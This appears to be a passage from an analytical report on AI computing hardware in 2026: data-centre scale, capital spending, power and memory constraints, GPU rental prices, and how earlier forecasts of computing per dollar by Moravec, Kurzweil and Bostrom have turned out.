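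Their figures for 2026 and 2027 allow an early test. Epoch AI tracks large data centres and expresses their capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Meta's Prometheus site set the record by this measure in May 2026, at 760,000. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle, an Amazon site used by the AI developer Anthropic, first in November, with 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment. Adding Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling and other losses at such sites brings the total to about 1,200 megawatts.

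The number of chips is harder to check. Elon Musk's company SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026. TechRadar's *SpaceX säger sig kunna bygga mer datorkapacitet än Google gjort* reports that Musk has said its Colossus 2 site was using 550,000 GPUs on 25 September. Epoch AI estimated the cost of New Carlisle at $35 billion in May, according to the website Tech Jack Solutions.

| | Extrapolated, June 2026 | Extrapolated, June 2027 | Largest site found in 2026 |
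|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 500,000 | 1 million | 760,000 (Prometheus, May) |
| Chips | 300,000 | 500,000 | 550,000 (Colossus 2, September) |
| Power | 0.6 GW | 1 GW | 1.2 GW (New Carlisle, November) |
| Cost | $14 billion | $25 billion | $35 billion (New Carlisle, May) |

Growth has so far been faster than the extrapolation. If the $35 billion includes buildings, they would account for about $10 billion of it, and cost would exceed the extrapolation by less than the table suggests. The comparison is also rough because Epoch AI measures speed at 8 bits and Pilz and colleagues measure it at 16, and because a company may not use a whole data centre as one machine.

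Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing power at a single site has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since August 2024. That rate is based on ten record-holders, and it ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 when Epoch AI varied its estimates to reflect their errors, so the older rate of 2.5 remains possible. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would have 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and it expects no site to go much beyond that until late 2027, by which time the extrapolated trend would have caught up. Meta's Hyperion would then reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028, compared with an extrapolated 3 million in June 2028.

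Growth looks harder after 2028. The largest planned site on Epoch AI's list, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should need about 2.7 GW in total by mid-2028. Reaching 9 GW by June 2030 would mean more than tripling that in two years. The list includes only projects already under construction, so a larger one could still appear.

### Paying for them

Company budgets have grown almost as fast as the cost of the largest machines. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together raised their capital spending, which covers long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment, from $224 billion in 2024 to $413 billion in 2025 (Quartz, 2026). Their latest guidance for 2026 totals $720–740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Some of this spending has little to do with AI. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud division.

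A single company may now be able to afford a $200 billion machine, since Google expects to spend about that much in 2026 alone. But the four companies are running short of cash. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell to $62 billion in the year to September from $209 billion a year earlier, and in the third quarter it was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operations would bring in. They would have to borrow the difference or draw on savings.

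SpaceX is already borrowing on this scale. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs* reports that the money might pay for 360,000 Rubin GPUs in 5,000 cabinets, or $8 million a cabinet. In 16-bit arithmetic, they would be about seven times as fast as Colossus for nearly six times the price. A dollar would buy about 27% more speed than it did in Colossus two years earlier, well short of the 70% that the trend implies. Rubin's advantage is greater for numbers with fewer bits. Musk has confirmed the loan but not which chips it will buy.

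### Power and chip supply

Pilz and colleagues expected power to be the main obstacle to growth before 2030. They were less worried about chips, because a machine with 2 million of them would take between 1% and 27% of world chip production in 2030. The range is wide because estimates of current production and its growth vary.

SpaceX has faced both limits in 2026. In August, Space Daily's *SpaceX spent $15.8 billion building AI compute infrastructure in just three months* described chips and memory as the emerging physical limits on its expansion. In October, Musk said that power generation, cooling and related equipment were holding the company back more than chips, according to *"Спейсекс" може да задмине "Гугъл" по мощности за AI за 18 месеца* from the Bulgarian news service БНТ Новини.

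TechRadar reports that Colossus 2 has 89 gas turbines that can generate about 2.5 GW, but environmental rules will eventually limit them to about 1.24 GW. The grid should supply another 1.2 GW, but analysts think the site will still be about 0.3 GW short. Microsoft, meanwhile, cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

Companies that cannot get enough power in one place can link several sites. Google reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 this way, and OpenAI reportedly did the same with GPT-4.5. If the practice spreads, the largest single machine could stop growing while the largest training runs continue to use more computing power.

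### Who owns the capacity

Companies owned less than 40% of the AI supercomputer performance in Pilz and colleagues' dataset in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The real shift may be larger, because companies publish less about their machines. The performance of the leading public machines grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, compared with 2.7 for those owned by companies. El Capitan, the largest known public system, cost about $600 million and has 22% of the speed of Colossus.

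A buyer with a constant budget can get a faster machine each year and still fall further behind the largest ones. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much speed each year, a university that spends the same amount every year could afford a machine five times as fast after six years. The leading machine would be about 240 times as fast by then, so the speed of the university's machine relative to it would have fallen to about a fiftieth of what it was. Falling prices therefore give more buyers access to a given amount of computing, but not to the largest machines.

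A few companies also own a growing share of AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 63% of the world's total in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Google alone has about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

Many users of AI hardware rent it. OpenAI and Anthropic own little of the hardware they use, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that they had access to 1.7 million and 1.2 million H100-equivalents, respectively, at the end of 2025. Epoch AI separately estimates that OpenAI has 10–15% of the world's working AI capacity and that the five best-equipped developers together probably have less than half. Universities can rent too, but Pilz and colleagues note that more than a few thousand chips is often too expensive for them, even for short periods.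 Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs.

Machines in the United States had about 70% of the performance in Pilz and colleagues' data in 2019 and 75% in March 2025. China's share rose from 20% to about 40% in early 2022, then fell to 15%, though the peak may reflect gaps in the data. The US total was 17 times the European Union's. Epoch AI counts by owner rather than location and puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing rented abroad.

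Chinese buyers benefit less from falling prices because of export controls. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a site in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100-equivalents and a capital cost of $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. Colossus cost about $50,000 per H100, including $3 billion for the building. The gap could narrow if the United States allows large sales. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argues that 3 million H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

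### Whether lower prices cause the spending

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal, because people found many new uses for the cheaper power. The closest parallel in computing is electricity use. Each year, the leading AI supercomputers did 34% more work per watt, yet their power use doubled.

The same argument applies to money. Economists call the response of buyers to price the elasticity of demand. It is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%, and total spending rises as prices fall only if it is greater than 1. If falling prices explained all the growth in the leading AI supercomputers, their elasticity would be:

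ln(growth in speed) ÷ ln(gain per dollar) = ln 2.5 ÷ ln(2.5 ÷ 1.9) ≈ 3.3

Government supercomputers suggest that falling prices don't fully explain the rise in spending. Frontier was a million times as fast as ASCI Red and cost about 11 times as much, without adjusting for inflation. The same formula gives an elasticity of only 1.2. Computing had also been getting cheaper for decades before the recent surge in spending, without causing a comparable one.

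Pilz and colleagues attribute the surge mainly to investment. Products such as GPT-3 and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot showed that AI could be commercially useful. This attracted money for larger machines, which produced better models and more customers. In this account, buyers want more computing than before at any given price, so spending could have risen even if prices had stayed the same.

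Google's models now process almost 32 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a minute, four times as many as a year ago, according to *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*, an article on the Israeli news site ynet. Customers may be using more because each token is cheaper or because the models have improved, and usage figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

Spending is even weaker evidence. Companies build for the demand they expect, and some capacity may go unused. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya has warned that financing pressure and construction delays could leave computing capacity idle in 2027. Higher spending may also reflect higher prices rather than more computing.

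A better test would keep the product the same. If a company cut the price of one model but not of a similar one, a researcher could compare how use of the two changed. The Jevons pattern would appear if a model came to need less computing per request and customers then made so many more requests that its total computing rose. Meta may provide a case, because it expects to make its Muse model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Total computing for Muse would then rise only if use grew by more than the efficiency gain. Even if it did, Meta would have to show that people were not simply responding to a better model.

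## Why market prices can rise while the technology improves

The cost of making a chip depends on technology and the price of parts such as memory. The price a buyer pays also depends on demand for the chip, so a shortage can raise the price even when the cost stays the same. Many hardware and rental prices rose in 2026, although the newest chips did far more work than earlier ones.

### What the price covers

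The two dies in NVIDIA's GB300 together cover about 1,650 square millimetres. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 62 of these dies, enough for 31 processors, and costs roughly $15,000, judging by reported prices. The silicon for one processor would then cost about $500 if every die worked. With one defect for every 10 square centimetres, 44% of the dies would be free of defects and the cost would rise to about $1,100. The cost would be lower if NVIDIA also used dies with damaged sections.

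Epoch AI's comparison with the H100 implies that a GB300 sold for about $43,000 in late 2025. *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, is about 75%. If that company-wide figure holds for the GB300, the chip costs about $11,000 to produce. About $10,000 of this would go on memory, testing, packaging (joining the dies and memory stacks into one unit) and other parts.

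The buyer of a full cabinet also pays for CPUs, networking, cooling and assembly. In *AI算力成本节节攀升，GPU价格"像石油一样"随供需起伏*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 潘 puts the price of a GB300 cabinet at about $5 million, or $70,000 for each of its 72 GPUs.

| Part of the price of a GB300 in a full cabinet | Rough amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Processor silicon | $500–1,100 | 1% |
| Memory, packaging, testing and other production costs | $10,000 | 14% |
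| NVIDIA's margin on the chip | $32,000 | 46% |
| Rest of the cabinet, including the server maker's margin | $27,000 | 39% |

This split is a rough estimate. The chip price dates from late 2025 and the cabinet price from mid-2026, so the last row includes any rise in the chip's price in between. NVIDIA also earns part of that row because it sells CPUs and network equipment. Its margin has to pay for research, chip design and software.

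A cloud provider adds a margin of its own. At 2025 prices, an H100 with its share of the servers and network cost about $45,000, and its share of the building cost about $18,000. If the provider spreads the hardware cost over six years and the building cost over 15, and pays 8 cents per kilowatt-hour for 1.6 kilowatts, each chip costs about $9,800 a year. If customers rent the chip 80% of the time, the provider must charge $1.40 an hour to cover this, before interest and staff. A rent of $2 leaves a margin of 60 cents and a rent of $3 leaves $1.60, so a 50% increase in rent makes the margin about 2.7 times as large.

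### How a shortage raises prices

Manufacturers can't quickly make more chips when demand jumps, so the price rises until enough buyers give up. How far it has to rise depends on the elasticity of demand:

new price ÷ old price = (quantity wanted at the old price ÷ quantity available)^(1 ÷ elasticity)

Suppose customers want 20% more GPU-hours than exist. The price rises by about 10% if the elasticity of demand is 2, but by 44% if it is 0.5. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) argues that demand is fairly inelastic for now, because AI tools give their users a return of five to ten times what they cost. SemiAnalysis is a research firm that also helps arrange GPU rentals, and it offers little evidence for that return beyond its own experience.

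A surplus lowers prices. With an elasticity of 0.5, prices would fall by 31% if there were 20% more GPU-hours than customers wanted, and they could fall much further in a larger surplus. Renting out an idle GPU costs its owner little beyond the electricity, or about 13 cents an hour in the example above, so a provider may accept far less than $1.40.

Memory makers have repeatedly expanded when prices were high, but new factories take years to open, so the extra supply has often arrived after demand weakened. Graphics cards had two shortages before the present one, in 2017–18 and 2020–22, when cryptocurrency miners competed with gamers for them and many cards sold well above their list price. Pandemic supply problems made the later shortage worse. Both ended after mining became less profitable. NVIDIA's gross margin fell from 64.9% to 56.9% in its 2023 financial year, according to IBTimes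 UK's *'Freefall': Ken Griffin's GPU Warning Gets Blunt Backing From Michael Burry*.

AI chip prices also spiked in 2023. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives an average rent of $6.62 an hour for the H100 in the second half of that year. By July 2025, the rent had fallen 58% to $2.79.

### The memory shortage

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM. Their output is growing, but demand from AI data centres has grown faster, and they have moved production towards server memory and HBM. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers*, HBM needs about four times as much wafer area as ordinary DRAM of the same capacity. A Vera Rubin cabinet contains about 20.7 terabytes of HBM. Manufacturers could use the same wafer area to make about 83 terabytes of ordinary DRAM, enough for about 5,000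 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose 90–95% in the first quarter of 2026, and analysts projected another rise of 58–63% in the second. Together, those increases would triple the price in six months. Samsung and SK hynix had raised their 2026 prices for HBM3E, the high-bandwidth memory in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, by only about 20%. Products that use a lot of ordinary DRAM were therefore exposed to larger price increases than the HBM3E figure suggests.

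NVIDIA's DGX Spark desktop computer went on sale for $3,999 in October 2025, and NVIDIA raised the price to $4,699 the following February. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark gets $700 price hike as memory shortages bite* reports that the company blamed tight memory supplies. *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* (Funk, 2026) reports that the price rose to $6,995 in October. The computer has not changed, so a dollar buys 43% less of it than at launch.

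A new version with 64 gigabytes of memory instead of 128 costs $4,999. The price difference between the two versions is about $31 per extra gigabyte. That retail figure may include extra profit, but it shows how much of the price now depends on memory.

The price of NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation graphics card, has risen even more. It was about $8,565 at launch in March 2025, $13,250 earlier in 2026 and then $16,000, according to The New Indian Express. The head of CloudPe, an Indian cloud provider, told the newspaper that demand and component costs, especially memory, explain most of NVIDIA's pricing. These prices don't show how much of the rise comes from demand and how much from component costs.

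### Server prices

In August, companies that build servers for Microsoft, Google, Oracle and others told their customers to expect higher prices on systems with NVIDIA's chips. Bloomberg reported that the increases would exceed 15% in many cases on systems shipping from early 2027. The increases apply to both Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems and depend on how much memory the systems contain. Stanciuc points out that NVIDIA is not absorbing the extra cost, despite its margin.

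In late November the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported that Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro were raising prices months after customers had signed contracts, typically by 25–30% and sometimes by 45%. Servers with GPUs had gone up by at least 20–30%, while CPU servers, in which memory is a larger part of the cost, had at least tripled in price. A memory shortage would produce this pattern. If memory makes up a tenth of a server's price and then triples, the server costs 20% more. If memory makes up half, the server's price doubles.

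Prices of other parts have been unstable too. A server seller quoted by 潘 said the cost of a cabinet's components, including wafers, packaging, networking and cooling, could move by as much as 40% in a week. The seller also said NVIDIA could ask almost any price. NVIDIA replied that prices depend on component costs and that it sets them with server makers.

A buyer who moves to a newer generation can still get more computing for the money. One customer expected to pay about $7 million for a Vera Rubin cabinet, 40% more than for a GB300 cabinet. Vera Rubin does 2.3 times as many 4-bit operations per second, so speed per dollar rises by about two-thirds. Memory capacity hardly changes, so memory per dollar falls by about a quarter.

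### Rental prices

An hour of GPU time has no single market price. Customers can rent on demand or sign contracts lasting from a month to five years. Most large contracts are private. Posted prices are easier to collect, but providers may leave them unchanged for months while customers rent more of their machines.

The main indices track different kinds of rental prices. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers each month about one-year H100 contracts, and checks their answers against actual deals. Silicon Data (2025) tracks on-demand rental prices and adjusts them for location, system size and the connections between chips. Ornn, a platform for trading computing time, publishes an index of spot prices, which are the prices for immediate short-term use.

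All the measures below rose, but by very different amounts and from different levels.

| H100 price per hour | Earlier | Later | Rise | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contracts | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | 38% | SemiAnalysis |
| Silicon Data's on-demand index | Just under $2 (January) | Close to $3 (August) | About 50% | *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) |
| Ornn's index | $2.69 (early August) | $3.28 (7 September) | 22% | 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* |
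| List price at Nebius, a GPU cloud provider | $3.85 (September) | $4.50 (October) | 17% | Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) |
| Amazon's Capacity Blocks, reserved in advance | $5.19 (August) | $5.97 (October) | 15% | Westenberg (2026), in *Is Compute the New Oil?* |
| Index of completed rentals | $2.62 (mid-September) | $2.74 (16 October) | 5% | EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) |

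In October, an hour on the same model of chip cost from $2.74 to $5.97, depending on the seller and the terms. EconoTimes reports a median advertised price of $3.53, based on 36 listings. Even the higher rates are below the late 2023 average. At $3 an hour instead of $2, the 694-GPU-hour job described earlier would cost about $2,080.

Two news reports on Ornn's October data give different figures for how much prices had risen since January. Both cite the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z).

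| Chip | Asianet Newsable | *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 160% | 143% |
| B200 | 120% | 111% |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 65% | 73% |
| H100 | 35% | 54% |
| A100 | Higher than in January | 9% |

The original article, by Sternstein (2026) in *Charts of the Week*, has one chart showing the change in rents since the start of the year and another showing how far current rents exceed what they would have been if each chip had lost value steadily over six years. The second chart's figures range from 9% to 143%. The lowest and highest figures in the Russian report are the same, so its numbers probably came from the wrong chart. The figures of 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100 are therefore more likely to be the real changes since January.

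Ornn's figures also show a much larger rise when measured from March than from January. In its index, H100 and B200 rents fell during the first quarter to about 23% below their January level. The B200's rent then rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April, according to the investor Tunguz.

The indices differ most on the B200. Silicon Data's index rose from just under $5 in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 in August, an increase of less than a fifth, whereas Ornn's more than doubled by October. Their August and September levels are similar, so most of the difference comes from their prices for the start of the year. The H100's price increase is better established because it appears in contracts, on-demand rents and list prices.

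Rental prices have fallen for the oldest chips and risen for newer ones. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks posted prices at 75 providers. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median price for chips released before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour. The median for chips released from 2020 to 2023, such as the A100 and H100, rose from $1.35 to $1.60. For chips released since 2024, it rose from $2.12 to $5.45, but part of that increase may come from more expensive models being added to the index.

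Around the start of December, Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* quoted the cloud provider Neysa as saying that customers renewing one-year H100 contracts were paying 50–70% more. At about the same time, S&P Global Energy, which publishes benchmark commodity prices, announced daily assessments of GPU rents. It said differences between providers, services and contracts made computing costs hard to compare.

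### Why rents rose

An H100 installed in 2023 now costs more to rent, even though its owner paid for the memory years ago. The memory shortage affects older chips indirectly, by limiting the supply of new ones. SemiAnalysis reports that server makers raised prices by more than their own costs had risen. Some cloud providers then delayed or abandoned projects that no longer looked profitable, so capacity that customers expected did not arrive.

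Demand for AI services was rising at the same time. SemiAnalysis attributes this to image and video generation and, above all, to AI agents, which call a model many times to complete one task. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $30 billion one quarter later. Sternstein links the rise in rents since April to growing use of AI models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, though OpenRouter handles only a small part of total use.

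Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* has some of the clearest evidence that rising demand pushed prices up. Between March and September 2026, on-demand providers listed 13% more A100 capacity, and the share rented rose from 74% to 90%, so customers rented about 37% more capacity even though the spot price rose 20%. If a shrinking supply had caused the price rise, they would have rented less. Ornn does not establish which kinds of work drove the increase.

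Power and construction also limit supply. Chamath Palihapitiya, whose firm Social Capital measured a 45% rise in H100 rents since December 2025, attributes the increase to a lack of electricity. New GPUs can't compete with the ones already running until they have power and a finished building. By spring 2026, customers had booked all the capacity due to open until August or September.

Financing affects who gets that capacity. Cloud providers that specialise in GPUs often borrow to buy them, and lenders offer better terms when a customer has signed a contract as long as the loan. Providers therefore prefer to sell large blocks of capacity for four or five years, mostly to AI laboratories, which leaves fewer machines for short rentals. SemiAnalysis adds that laboratories have been renewing their old H100 contracts instead of returning the chips to the market. Some of those renewals run until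 2028.

### Large and small buyers

Buyers who signed contracts before the rise are partly protected. *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that customers who fixed their prices in earlier years now pay less than the spot price, at least until their contracts expire. Large technology companies can also secure hardware and memory through long-term agreements. CloudPe bought many of its GPUs before prices rose, but still expects cloud prices in India to rise 15–20% over the next 12 to 18 months.

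Small customers more often rent on demand, where the shortage is worst. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April. When its staff looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers they asked had none left, and some large providers had stopped renting out single servers. Customers paid as much as $14 an hour for spare B200s at Amazon. On-demand prices can also change at short notice. 潘 reports that Nebius raised its prices by about 30% in June, four months before the increase in the table.

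Longer contracts are cheaper per hour but require a large commitment. In Ornn's August figures, the hourly price of a three-year H100 contract was 68% of the one-month price. If the one-month price is $3 an hour, 64 GPUs for three years would cost about $3.4 million, and a typical 25% prepayment would be about $860,000. A customer who can't raise that money pays almost 50% more per hour. Neysa says most of its clients wanted contracts of six to 12 months two years ago, but new clients are now signing up for at least three years. Many venture capital investors refuse to fund such deals because AI models change so quickly.

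Some large buyers also face higher server prices after signing, including the trading firms Jane Street, Optiver and Hudson River Trading. According to Al Bayan, they keep accepting the increases because computing capacity has become strategically important to them.

### Signs that the rise is temporary

The research firm TrendForce expects memory to remain scarce through 2027. A sustained fall in DRAM contract prices would be the earliest sign that the shortage was ending sooner. Server prices would probably fall some months later, because companies order servers long before delivery.

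SemiAnalysis considers the share of on-demand machines in use a better guide to rents than the posted price, which providers change only occasionally. If H100s became easy to find at current rates, providers would probably cut prices. SemiAnalysis is also watching how quickly new GB300 systems come into service and whether the AI laboratories' revenue keeps growing. In the spring, it thought rents were more likely to rise than fall.

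Longer contracts already include an expected decline. Ornn puts the hourly price of a three-year H100 contract at 68.2% of the one-month price and that of a five-year contract at 59.8%. For both to be fair, an hour in the last two years of the longer contract has to be worth about 47% of today's one-month price:

(5 × 59.8 − 3 × 68.2) ÷ 2 ≈ 47

The same calculation gives 31% for the B200 and 74% for the A100. These are analysts' estimates, not actual offers, and part of the discount rewards commitment. Still, the estimates imply that the newest chips will lose value much faster than recent rents suggest.

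Ken Griffin, the founder of the investment firm Citadel, warned in October that GPU rents could go into "freefall" if supply exceeded demand. He compared this with the fibre-optic networks of around 2000, when companies built more capacity than customers needed and prices collapsed. The investor Michael Burry agreed. IBTimes UK notes that GPU rents showed no sign of a surplus at the time of the warning.

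A possible sign of easing prices appeared on 4 December. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that AI developers had begun reselling rented computing time they could not use, and that prices for multi-year rentals were falling. The evidence comes from brokers, who describe the resale market as small, and the main example is one unnamed startup. At almost the same time, Neysa's customers were facing price increases of 50–70% on one-year contracts. Both reports could be true if computing is still scarce now but buyers expect it to be cheaper in a few years.

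## How earlier forecasts turned out

For decades people have forecast computers that would be very cheap, very small or very fast, and many of the deadlines have now passed or are close. Whether a forecast came true often depends on the number format used to measure speed. Forecasters in the 1990s and 2000s counted operations on ordinary computers, which mostly used 32- or 64-bit numbers, so using 4-bit speeds makes their predictions look more accurate than they were.

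### A brain's worth of computing for $1,000

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina seems to process about ten images a second, each with a million points. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

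Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought Kasparov might plausibly apply the equivalent of about a thirtieth of his brain's computing power to chess. The check is weak because Moravec had no independent measurement of that fraction.

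Computer performance seemed to be doubling every year in the late 1990s, and he expected 10¹⁴ instructions a second to reach home computers before 2030. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. The table shows how much speed $1,000 has bought recently, based on theoretical peak speeds without sparsity. The DGX Spark is the only complete computer listed.

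| Hardware | Price | Number format | Operations per second for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD RX 7600 graphics card | $269 (2023) | 32-bit | 8 × 10¹³ |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090 graphics card | $1,999 (2025) | 32-bit | 5 × 10¹³ |
| NVIDIA GB300 | About $43,000 (late 2025) | 16-bit | 5 × 10¹³ |
| NVIDIA GB300 | About $43,000 (late 2025) | 8-bit | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| NVIDIA GB300 | About $43,000 (late 2025) | 4-bit | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ |
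| DGX Spark | $3,999 (October 2025) | 4-bit | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| DGX Spark | $6,995 (October 2026) | 4-bit | 7 × 10¹³ |

Moravec was nearly right about speed. The RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, peaks at about 1.05 × 10¹⁴ 32-bit operations a second, so it reached his target about five years early. US consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so its launch price was about $1,000 in 1998 dollars, though the rest of the computer costs extra. He based his estimate on image processing, a task that suits graphics cards.

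He was far too optimistic about memory. He assumed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) stores about one byte, or 100 terabytes in total. He also thought computers would continue to have about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, as they had since the 1940s. The DGX Spark has 0.0003 bytes per 4-bit operation per second. The difference in price between its two versions works out to $31 a gigabyte. At that rate, 100 terabytes would cost $3.1 million, and $1,000 would buy only 32 gigabytes.

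Moravec had been making such forecasts since the 1970s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) he recalls first estimating the brain's speed at 10¹² operations a second. He thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could link a million microprocessors and reach that speed in about ten years. His 1978 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, also gives ten years. Nobody paid for such a project. By the end of the 1970s he expected a supercomputer to reach the same speed in about 20 years, and ASCI Red did so in 1997.

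In the mid-1980s he raised the brain estimate to 10¹³ operations a second and forecast that a $10,000 computer would match it by 2020 or 2030. In 2016, NVIDIA's P100 did 1.9 × 10¹³ operations a second at 16 bits. Epoch AI's comparison with the GB300 implies that the P100 cost about $8,000 in today's money, so the chip alone met the forecast at least four years early.

### Kurzweil's accelerating curve

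The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected progress to speed up. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2019. He also used this estimate of the brain's speed in Edge's *The Singularity*. A timeline in Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything* gives 2020 as the year when $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second.

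His 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, has an appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), that fits a formula to twentieth-century computers:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11)

The formula's exponent grows exponentially, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Under the formula, the doubling time falls from about 14 months in 2000 to 11 months in 2023, when $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second. In 2023 the RX 7600 offered 8 × 10¹³ for $1,000, less than a hundredth of that. At a doubling time of 2.5 years, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ around 2040, about 17 years later than forecast.

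*Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds the RX 7600 to Kurzweil's chart and argues that the trend continued "essentially unabated" from 1900 to 2023, disputing recent estimates of a two- to three-year doubling time. Kurzweil's formula puts $1,000 of computing at 2.5 × 10⁹ calculations a second in 2000, so the RX 7600 represents a 32,000-fold gain in 23 years, or a doubling about every year and a half. That is close to Nordhaus's rate for 1945 to 2006, but Kurzweil's formula predicted a 4-million-fold gain. Part of the actual gain also came from a one-time switch from general-purpose processors to graphics cards.

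Kurzweil's own recent figures also fall short of his forecast. *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of his remarks from 2022 to 2025, describes a 75-quadrillion-fold gain in computing per dollar since 1939. The latest NVIDIA chip he cites offers about half a trillion calculations a second per dollar, or 5 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000, which is a twentieth of what he had forecast for 2023. His figure is close to what 4-bit ratings give.

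In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil lowered his estimate for the brain a hundredfold, to 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The RTX 5090 reaches that speed, so the forecast would be almost on time if judged by the new target. The lower target requires 6.6 fewer doublings, which would take about 16 years at one doubling every 2.5 years.

### The largest machines and the doubling time

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, made a similar comparison using the world's fastest supercomputers instead of $1,000 machines. He took Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second as his lower estimate for the brain. He got his upper estimate by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and rounding the result to 10¹⁷. The fastest supercomputer in late 1997 did 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Assuming that speed would double every 12 to 18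 months, he expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁴ between 2004 and 2008 and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024.

Both forecasts came true within those ranges, in 64-bit arithmetic. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed 10¹⁴ by October 2005, as Bostrom noted in a postscript, and Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018. Speed doubled about every 15 months between 1997 and 2018. Higher spending accounts for less than one of the 16 doublings, because ASCI Red cost about $110 million in today's money and Summit about $200 million.

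Bostrom did better than Kurzweil partly because he used a range of constant doubling times rather than assuming that progress would accelerate. He also warned that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond about 2012. Growth at the top of the TOP500 list slowed earlier than that, in 2008.

Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines (2020) assumed that the computing a dollar buys would double about every 2.5 years. That is almost exactly the rate Epoch AI found for GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. For AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025, Epoch AI estimates a little faster doubling, every 1.7 years, but this is an early check on a forecast that covers decades. In 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. The forecast date for an AI capability can therefore change by a decade even when a forecast of hardware prices is holding up well.

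### From hardware to human-level AI

A forecast about the speed of computers can be right even if a computer with that speed cannot do what a brain does. Nobody knows how much speed would be enough. Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶ operations a second was for reproducing the functions of brain regions, and he thought simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take about 10¹⁹. Bostrom later reported that a detailed simulation planned by the Blue Brain project would need 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second for a whole brain.

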